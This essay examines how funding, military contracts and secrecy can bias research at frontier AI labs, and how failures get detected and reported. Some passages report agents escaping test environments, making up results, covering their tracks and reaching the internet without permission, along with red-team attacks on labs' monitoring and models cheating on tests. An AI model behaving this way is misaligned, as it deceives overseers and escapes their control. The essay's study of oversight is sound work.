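OpenAI's economic research once belonged to a team that studied how ready the world was for very advanced AI. The company disbanded that team in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and moved the economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. According to Wired, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. Lehane is a veteran lobbyist whose job is to make the company's case to governments, and the economists' findings could make that job harder.

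Wired based its central claim, that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on AI's economic harms, on four unnamed people. They linked the change to the departure of at least two members of the research team. One was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. According to unnamed sources cited by Wired, he wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

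The response from OpenAI's management to him is better documented, because Wired obtained a copy of a memo by Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects, but argued that it should build solutions as well as point out problems, because it was not only a research institution but also put AI into the world. An OpenAI spokesman told Wired on the record that the economic research had broadened since Chatterji's arrival and covered disruption as well as benefits.

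The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) wrote in an April New York Times essay, reprinted as *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, that Lehane and his team "appeared to deprioritize" several projects that might have produced unflattering results. The projects covered AI's environmental impact, differences in ChatGPT use between men and women and between cities and the countryside, ChatGPT's influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Sun attributed this to "multiple sources" without naming them. An unnamed employee who had worked with Lehane said Lehane would respond to critical papers by refusing to release anything about a problem "until we have a solution for it".

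Lehane gave Sun a different account under his own name. He said he wanted the economists to inform public policy and not to do "niche" academic work: "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." That would be a normal instruction from a company to its staff, but it fits the list of projects poorly, because governments would have obvious uses for a study of AI's environmental impact or a long-run forecast of employment.

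The rule the employee described resembles Kwon's memo, and it makes sense for some findings, such as security flaws, which a company should usually fix before disclosing. But OpenAI can't fix unemployment by changing its software, and governments can't start working on a remedy until someone has described the problem. If OpenAI waited for a solution to every economic harm, it might never publish some of its most important findings.

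OpenAI has continued to publish on these subjects. According to Axios, the company reported that women had come to use ChatGPT slightly more than men, closing an earlier gap. Sun's sources had named the gender gap as one of the sidelined subjects. The published result doesn't refute them, because it was good news, but it also doesn't show that OpenAI had suppressed an earlier, worse result.

In April 2026 the company published a study by the labour economist Alex Martin Richmond, which put 18% of American jobs at relatively higher risk of near-term elimination. Morningstar reported that the study considered reorganisation or expansion more likely than outright losses even among those jobs. The report on this work, *The AI jobs transition framework*, also warns against "understating long-run impact". Sun's sources said long-run forecasting was one of the projects that had lost priority.

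OpenAI says it also supports outside economists and brings some onto its team part-time to lead their own projects. How much this helps depends on whether they can publish an unwelcome result without the company's consent.

The allegation that OpenAI discouraged unfavourable economic research is fairly credible. Two publications reported it, and Kwon's memo and Lehane's remarks confirm that managers wanted research to serve the company's wider aims. But the publications' anonymous sources may overlap, and staff who speak on the record have limited legal protection. Sun described projects that lost priority, not finished papers that OpenAI blocked. The decision to drop a project was compromised if a company with nothing to lose from the result would have continued it. Internal records of why each project stopped would show whether that happened.

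### What other labs allow

Google DeepMind has tightened its publication rules too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Some said the company was reluctant to release papers that gave ideas to competitors or made its Gemini models look worse than others.

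The embargo mainly protects trade secrets, and it eventually ends. A six-month delay does little harm to a paper on a new training method, but it matters more for a paper about a danger in a product already in use. The reported reluctance to make Gemini look bad is closer to the complaint about OpenAI, and that report also relies on unnamed sources. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the rules spared researchers from spending time on work that would not be approved, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year.

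Sun found Anthropic's researchers less afraid to publish bad news than OpenAI's. In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported that a small but growing share of users handed very personal decisions to Claude and often regretted it. They also reported an experiment in which junior engineers who relied on AI coding tools finished only slightly faster and understood their own work less well.

It isn't always obvious which economic findings a lab would prefer to hide. Both results were unflattering to Anthropic, which sells such tools, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often warned publicly about job losses, so bad news about AI and work fits its reputation better than it would fit OpenAI's. A forecast of mass unemployment also implies that the product is powerful.

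### How missing papers mislead readers

Suppose a lab's economists run five careful studies of how AI affects the hiring of young workers. They find changes of −8%, −6%, −4%, −2% and 0%, an average of −4%. The results differ because each study covers different firms and years. If the lab publishes only the two mildest results, readers will see an average of −1%. Both papers are honest and would pass review, but together they make the harm look a quarter as large as the five studies found.

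A lab doesn't have to suppress every bad result for this to happen. Suppose the results of many studies follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The better half then average about 0.8σ above the mean, and the worse half 0.8σ below it. If the lab publishes a share a of the better half and a share b of the worse half, the average published result is

μ + 0.8σ × (a − b) / (a + b)

With a mean of −4%, a standard deviation of 3 points, and publication rates of 90% and 45%, the published average is about −3.2%. More studies would only make readers more confident in this wrong figure, not correct it.

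Research by outsiders can dilute the bias. If 15 independent studies also averaged −4%, adding the lab's two mild ones would move the overall average only to about −3.6%. Economists elsewhere can study hiring with payroll or government data, so OpenAI's silence on that subject would do limited damage. But only OpenAI has full records of what people ask ChatGPT about their careers, so if it drops that study, nobody else can do it properly.

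### What medicine has measured

The best measurements of a sponsor's influence come from drug research. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that had compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. (Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence.)

| What they compared | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
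|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |

If half of the independent studies favoured a treatment, about 64% of the sponsored studies would. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to be useful because its interval includes both a large increase and a decrease.

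Lundh and colleagues also checked for the usual signs of a badly run trial, such as poor random assignment of patients. Sponsored studies were no worse on most of these and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment, so the difference in results probably has other causes. A company may compare its drug with a weak or poorly dosed rival, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Some of the difference may have an innocent cause, because companies have good reason to pay for large trials only of drugs they expect to work.

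Turner and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, measured the effect of non-publication more directly. They could because companies had to register their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviewed the results. The agency judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 as if they had succeeded. The drugs looked about 32% more effective in the journals than in the agency's full records.

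Studies of AI research have so far counted topics more than results. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly focused on pre-release work, such as alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems in use, such as bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel et al., 2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 183 post-release evaluations. It found that developers' coverage of social impacts was thin and had declined for bias and environmental impact, while outside evaluators covered several social impacts more thoroughly.

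Both findings fit the claim that companies avoid unwelcome subjects, but there are other explanations. A lab may study alignment because doing so requires access to an unfinished model, and leave bias to universities because they can test the released product. Neither study shows whether a company-funded experiment is more likely to favour the company than an independent one on the same question.

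Researchers could start by comparing the benchmark scores labs report for their own models with the scores independent testers get for the same models under the same conditions. Unpublished research is harder to study because AI labs have no equivalent of the drug agency's register. Labs could create one by filing the question and method of each economic or safety study with an outside body before the work begins. That body could keep sensitive entries private for a year or two, then publish the full list so that anyone could see which studies had never been published.

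## Military funding: the Pentagon contracts

OpenAI had influence over FrontierMath because it paid for the benchmark, but in military work the labs receive the money. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each for prototype AI tools. No public source shows that this money changed a research finding, but much of the work is secret, so outsiders would probably not notice a distorted result. There is good evidence that the Pentagon pressed labs to loosen the limits on their models and penalised Anthropic when it refused.

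### What the agreements ask for

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced the awards on 14 July 2025. The $200 million is a ceiling, so a lab may earn much less. CDAO (2025) wrote that the labs would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry out multi-step tasks. The paperwork The Intercept published in September 2026 describes a closer relationship than a software sale.

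Under all four agreements, the Pentagon can give the labs test datasets for military uses, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and how they expect the technology to develop, and comment on its AI strategy. Their engineers and policy staff also join tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through.

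The Pentagon is also buying advice on risk. Each lab is to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting the dangers of its own future models. The stated reason is that the labs can see what technology is coming next. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the labs have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and have stressed risks that suit them, such as an arms race. A lab that sells AI to the military gains if the military fears falling behind. But nobody else knows as much about unreleased models, so the advice is worth having if someone independent checks it.

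The Intercept describes no contract term that sets a pass mark for the models or limits what the labs may publish about their own research. The contracts may still contain such terms, because the Pentagon blacked out the tasks it added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, lets the company's engineers work inside military commands. The Pentagon completely blacked out the amendment's section headed "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the Pentagon had not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks, so the comparison shows little.

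### The "minimal refusal rates" pages

Labs train their models to decline some requests, and the refusal rate is the share they decline. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the page with this wording was an early draft from the Pentagon, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also called the page a draft.

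There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A separate document signed by both sides indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 on 6 February. A government lawyer confirmed that the disputed text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

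It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause. The signed paper doesn't show which text OpenAI accepted, and government offices sometimes release the wrong file. The Intercept also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. But OpenAI confirmed in its denial that the Pentagon asked for the clause.

The request could have a legitimate purpose. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had good reasons to ask about disease, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An army has even more reason to ask about weapons. But "minimal" doesn't distinguish needless refusals from those that prevent unlawful or dangerous acts.

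### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had the strongest position in military AI at the start of 2026. Claude was then the only model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The best account of how Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts.

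In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording.

Anthropic's reasons for the proposed limits were partly moral and partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's training and testing had shown Claude was not safe for autonomous warfare or surveillance. He wrote that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic thought Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

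Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

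Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

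### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that the government was likely to fight the ruling.

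The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the case concerned a broader 2018 law covering the risk that anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. The majority held that the law can apply to a supplier with no bad motive. Anthropic couldn't switch off an installed model, but it shapes each new version in training, and the military will need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

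The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They disagreed with her about free speech, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term, not because of its views.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials from both parties filed a brief supporting the request, as Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). On 20 November, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force.

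The disagreement about motive also matters for research. If Lin is right, the government punished a lab for public criticism that drew partly on the lab's own tests, and other labs have reason to keep similar results to themselves. Even if the Washington court is right, Anthropic lost a large customer over its technical judgement that Claude wasn't ready. But there is no public evidence that any lab has since withheld or softened a result, and some OpenAI and Google employees openly filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

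### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI reached its deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later called the deal "definitely rushed". The company defended it as safer than Anthropic's, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Within days, critics objected that it left room for mass surveillance, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to add protections but had not yet signed them.

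Google signed later and apparently gave up more. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* confirmed through an unnamed source that Google had accepted "all lawful use". It also cited a report in The Information that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI said it kept "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google replied that it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

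| Lab | Uses it accepted | Control of safeguards | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most, but not lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Anthropic trains each model but can't alter or watch an installed one | Undisputed facts in a court order |
| OpenAI | Says it bars mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions | Claims "full discretion" | Company statements; the contract's oversight section is blacked out |
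| Google | "All lawful use" | Reportedly changes safety settings on request | Press reports citing unnamed sources |

By May 2026 the Pentagon had AI procurement contracts with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

A written ban is hard to enforce if the lab can't see what the customer does. Anthropic's limits on military use are purely contractual, and it can't see the military's prompts or the risk scores that the military version of Claude gives them. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safeguards would mean more if it published how it learns of violations.

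Adjustable safeguards also make published safety tests less informative. The military uses a separate model family, Claude Gov, and Google may change its settings for the Pentagon, so test results for the public versions may not apply to the versions soldiers use. Readers of Meta's Llama 4 announcement had a similar problem, but they could download the released model and discover that it differed from the tested one.

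### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, a colleague at the AI Now Institute, make a broader argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They accuse AI labs of "safety revisionism", by which they mean borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering, dropping the demanding parts, and using what remains to get their models into military systems faster.

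In their account, proper safety work starts with the public deciding, through its elected representatives and regulators, how much risk it will accept from a technology. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then turn such a limit into a requirement for a particular system. At the strictest of the four standard safety levels, a protective system may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed.

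A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a safety requirement for one use in one setting. It is written after the requirement is set. Khlaaf and West complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework reverses this order by using a safety case to set the requirement. They also object that labs promise their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but neither define the term nor give a probability.

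They make the same complaint about testing. AI labs use "red-teaming" to mean trying out prompts that might produce harmful answers, but in computer security it means staging a realistic attack on an organisation to see whether it notices and responds. Labs also cite general benchmarks, whereas an aviation regulator certifies a particular aircraft design against requirements written for it. A commander can learn little from a high score on puzzles about whether a model can identify a target.

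The gap between the two kinds of evidence is large. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the strictest level takes about 30,000 realistic trials without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for an audit of training episodes.

### How well the charge holds up

The Pentagon's own safety standard, MIL-STD-882, partly supports Khlaaf and West. It requires engineers to identify each hazard, rate its severity and likelihood, and have an authorized official accept any remaining risk. A general benchmark score can't replace that work. But the standard treats software differently, because engineers can't calculate a program's chance of failure as they can a valve's. Instead, they rate how much control the software has over a hazard, and test it more rigorously the more control it has. Military practice therefore doesn't require a precise failure rate for a language model, but it does require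 more rigorous testing if the model will control weapons.

In 2025 DefenseScoop asked the Defense Department how it had vetted the four labs' models, for the article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An official answered that the department would assess risks during prototyping and was using "risk management practices". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said the official should have promised to test the models with the companies. Khlaaf pointed out that the department had recently halved its office for operational testing. She accepted that some experimental contracts don't need tests in advance, but thought these did because the Pentagon meant them for critical security problems.

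Anthropic was the only one of the four labs to answer DefenseScoop, and its answer illustrates Khlaaf and West's complaint. An official cited "rigorous safety testing", a certificate for responsible AI management, and Claude's rankings on public leaderboards, but none of these concerned a military task. The official cited one leaderboard, MASK, as evidence that Claude rarely makes things up, although MASK mainly tests whether a model will lie under pressure.

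According to the court record, the cloud companies that host Claude and the department itself run security tests and independent evaluations before each new model goes into operational use, with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these. This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted to show that the military could protect itself, but the government did not dispute it. At least for Claude, then, the lab has not taken over the Pentagon's job of testing the model. The evaluators compare the model's answers with people's, which Khlaaf and West consider a poor standard because models fail in different and less predictable ways.

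The February 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon also fits poorly with the argument that labs lower their standards to win military business. Anthropic gave up business by insisting that its model wasn't reliable enough for a particular use, while the Pentagon wanted that restriction removed. Judging whether a model is reliable enough for a specific use is closer to traditional engineering than relying on a leaderboard score.

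Their claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the training data has also held up poorly, since OpenAI's models have now proved theorems that nobody had proved before. Proving new theorems doesn't make a model dependable in battle, though, where it has to be right nearly every time and may have no computer to check its answer.

Khlaaf and West are right that the labs' public evidence falls well short of what engineers require for other dangerous machines. Their suggestion that the labs alone decide how much risk the military takes is less convincing. The charge of "safety revisionism" is also a criticism of methods, so it would apply even to a lab that reported every test honestly.

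### What secrecy could hide

Drug trials show that a funder can bias research without asking anyone to lie. Suppose a lab tests a model that identifies military vehicles in drone footage, and it is right 95% of the time in clear weather but 70% in haze. A manager who wants the contract renewed reports only the clear-weather figure. This omission would compromise the research, and it could be falsification if the agreement applies the federal misconduct rules.

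In open research, a rival group could run the model on hazy footage and publish the lower figure. If the project is classified, the footage, the model's settings and the report may all be secret, and most of the lab's safety researchers would lack the clearance to read them. A cleared colleague who noticed the omission could complain to an inspector general, but could go to prison for telling a journalist. If the model failed in the field, the lab might never hear about it.

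Public records laws give only limited access to information about these contracts. *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that 404 Media requested records on generative AI work funded by the Air Force Research Laboratory and received whole pages of redactions. Khlaaf and West note that military classification comes on top of the labs' own commercial secrecy, so a document may have to clear both before the public can see it.

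The lack of a known case is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 20% chance that military money had distorted at least one result. If the research were open and such a case had a 70% chance of coming to light, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 7%. If secrecy cut that chance to 10%, hearing of none would lower the estimate only to about 18%.

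The same reasoning gives no grounds for assuming the worst, because silence is no reason to raise the original estimate. Some of the secrecy is justified, since an enemy who knew that haze confused the model would wait for haze. The Pentagon could still have an independent office repeat a sample of the labs' classified tests and publish how often its results matched theirs, without naming the weapon or the weakness.

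## How failures are found and counted

Failures in military research are unusually hard to find because the work is secret, but labs can also keep most of their other research private. The failures described so far became public because outsiders repeated a test, an employee spoke out, a lab reported its own mistake, or invited investigators noticed something the lab had missed. Regulators have only recently gained the power to demand such information. Nobody has measured how often frontier labs' research goes wrong. The best-known rankings of labs mostly measure what companies disclose, and a lab that reports more failures than its rivals may well have had fewer.

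### Replication and staff

Replication is quickest when outsiders have the model or data behind a claim. Replication took days for Llama 4 but years for Google's chip-placement method, whose original test designs are still secret. A failed replication doesn't reveal its cause, such as whether a baseline was careless or dishonest. Outsiders also can't replicate a study that the lab never published.

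Employees can see unpublished results, and sometimes the messages that show what a colleague knew. But each employee sees only part of the company. At OpenAI, some staff knew about the agents' message board, but the leaders who handled the July response did not. Employees who speak up can also risk their jobs, as Chatterjee's dismissal from Google suggests.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, looks at whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but according to the index, Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of the company.

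### Self-disclosure and invited investigators

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) are right that no independent institution was in a position to discover incidents like the summer's hacking at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They wrote in Fortune that the public knew about these incidents "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". That isn't quite true of OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. Outsiders would probably never have learned that graders could read models' reasoning if Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't disclosed it.

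Labs sometimes invite outsiders to investigate failures. The best-known example is METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, although its agreed scope excluded what OpenAI's staff had known. Outsiders have also tested the labs' own detection methods. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week attempt to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents, with results published in March 2026, and a similar attempt at OpenAI, with results published in October. Both found several new weaknesses.

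On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, METR proposed that companies keep a systematic log of serious misbehaviour by their agents. Independent researchers would investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation in depth. They would try to establish which training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned remedy would address the cause (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

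The investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests removing part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. It accepts that all this could take weeks or months, but says a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

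METR's plan would cover the models' training, which the Hugging Face investigation left out. The lab would still have to agree to an investigation, whereas air-accident investigators don't need an airline's consent. The plan also covers only misbehaving agents, so an inflated benchmark score or a shelved economics paper would not lead to an investigation.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours.

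The definition is narrow. It covers loss of control over a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that training produces), but only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it under SB 53 only if it fit this last category, and whether it did is debatable.

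SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not silence or punish employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The protection would not help an economist whose study the company had dropped, or an engineer who thought a coding score was inflated.

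California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this is the part of the law closest to a research misconduct rule. If a lab invented the results of its bioweapons tests in a system card, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The Future of Life Institute lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among other state laws that were in force or due to take effect by mid-2026.

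Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident generally has to involve actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, which is more useful for checking research than incident reports are. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers, and EU whistleblower law has covered reports of breaches of the act.

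Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, because both reveal causes. Most research failures in frontier AI labs would count as near misses at worst, so laws focused on injury and damage will rarely reveal them.

The US Federal Trade Commission has a broader power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. In principle, the agency could treat a misleading benchmark score as deceiving customers. It can also compel a company to hand over dated messages and logs, which outsiders have lacked in nearly every case so far. But the public may see little of the evidence unless the agency brings a case.

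### Attempts at measurement

*Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) collected factors that make a model look more promising than it is. Leech and colleagues described more than 40 practices in *Questionable practices in machine learning* (2024), including contamination and selective reporting, with an emphasis on language models and public benchmarks. Their taxonomy covers research quality, not disclosure, and makes a good checklist for reviewers, but it doesn't show how common the practices are or which labs use them.

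The AI Safety Index compares companies. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
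| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− |

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the risk assessment grade comes closest to measuring research quality, because it covers how a company tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders review the tests. The experts judged this mainly from public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. The index uses some outside benchmark results, but it therefore measures what companies disclose and say they do much more than whether their results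 are correct.

For example, the index ranked OpenAI narrowly first for risk assessment, with the same letter grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It used evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. By then, agents in OpenAI's training runs had reached the internet without permission, but the experts couldn't have known because OpenAI had not disclosed it.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). Some of that fall may not reflect greater secrecy, since the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies they had not scored before, including xAI and DeepSeek. The index measures only disclosure, so a company could do well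 on it by describing a badly designed study in full.

METR had much better access for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information. The Decoder reported that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of a test environment, making up results or covering their tracks. METR's main conclusion was that agents used inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without humans knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026).

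For the Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the models and the companies' monitoring directly rather than relying only on what the companies disclosed. However, the report assesses the danger from AI agents, not the honesty or accuracy of the labs' research overall. It doesn't give the number of tasks the agents attempted, so the figure of 44 can't be converted to a rate. That figure also depends on what the companies noticed and shared, and would be lower if a company held back an incident or withdrew from the exercise.

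### Why a better lab can report more failures

The number of failures a lab discloses is, on average,

D = F × p × q

Here F is the number of failures that occurred, p is the chance that the lab detects a given failure, and q is the chance that it discloses one it has detected.

Suppose Lab A has 20 failures in a year, detects 80% of them and discloses 75% of those it detects. It reports 20 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 12. Lab B has 50 failures, detects 40% of them and discloses 20% of those it detects, so it reports 50 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4. Lab B had two and a half times as many failures as Lab A but reported a third as many, so ranking the labs by published failures would wrongly make Lab A look worse.

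The same problem affects comparisons over time. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, after it had improved its monitoring and promised to disclose incidents more systematically. Both changes would raise the count even if its agents were behaving better.

Reporting laws can also discourage companies from looking for failures. A duty to report makes a company more likely to disclose the failures it discovers, but if the duty covers only those failures, the company can reduce its legal exposure by looking less hard and finding fewer. SB 53's 15-day reporting limit, for instance, runs from the day of discovery. Regulators could reduce this incentive by setting a minimum standard for monitoring and by treating a failure that the company found itself more leniently than one it should have found but didn't.

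Outsiders could estimate the share of failures a lab catches by planting some. If a tester secretly makes an agent misbehave 40 times and the lab's monitors catch 30, the estimate is about 75% for that kind of misbehaviour. METR's attacks on the monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI come close to this, although they were designed to find weaknesses, not to estimate a rate.

Another method estimates the total number of failures by comparing two separate searches. Suppose a lab's own review finds 12 failures and an outside team finds 10, six of which are also on the lab's list. The lab found six of the outside team's ten, which suggests that it detects about 60% of all failures. The true total would then be about 12 / 0.6, or 20, including four that neither team found. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy failures and miss the hard ones. The method also requires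 the lab to show the outside team its full list, including unpublished failures.

### Models that cheat on tests

AI models can also produce a false result without any person intending it. A model that legitimately solves 50 of 100 tasks and cheats undetected on ten others receives a score of 60% instead of 50%. If nobody reads the transcripts, the lab will publish the wrong score in good faith.

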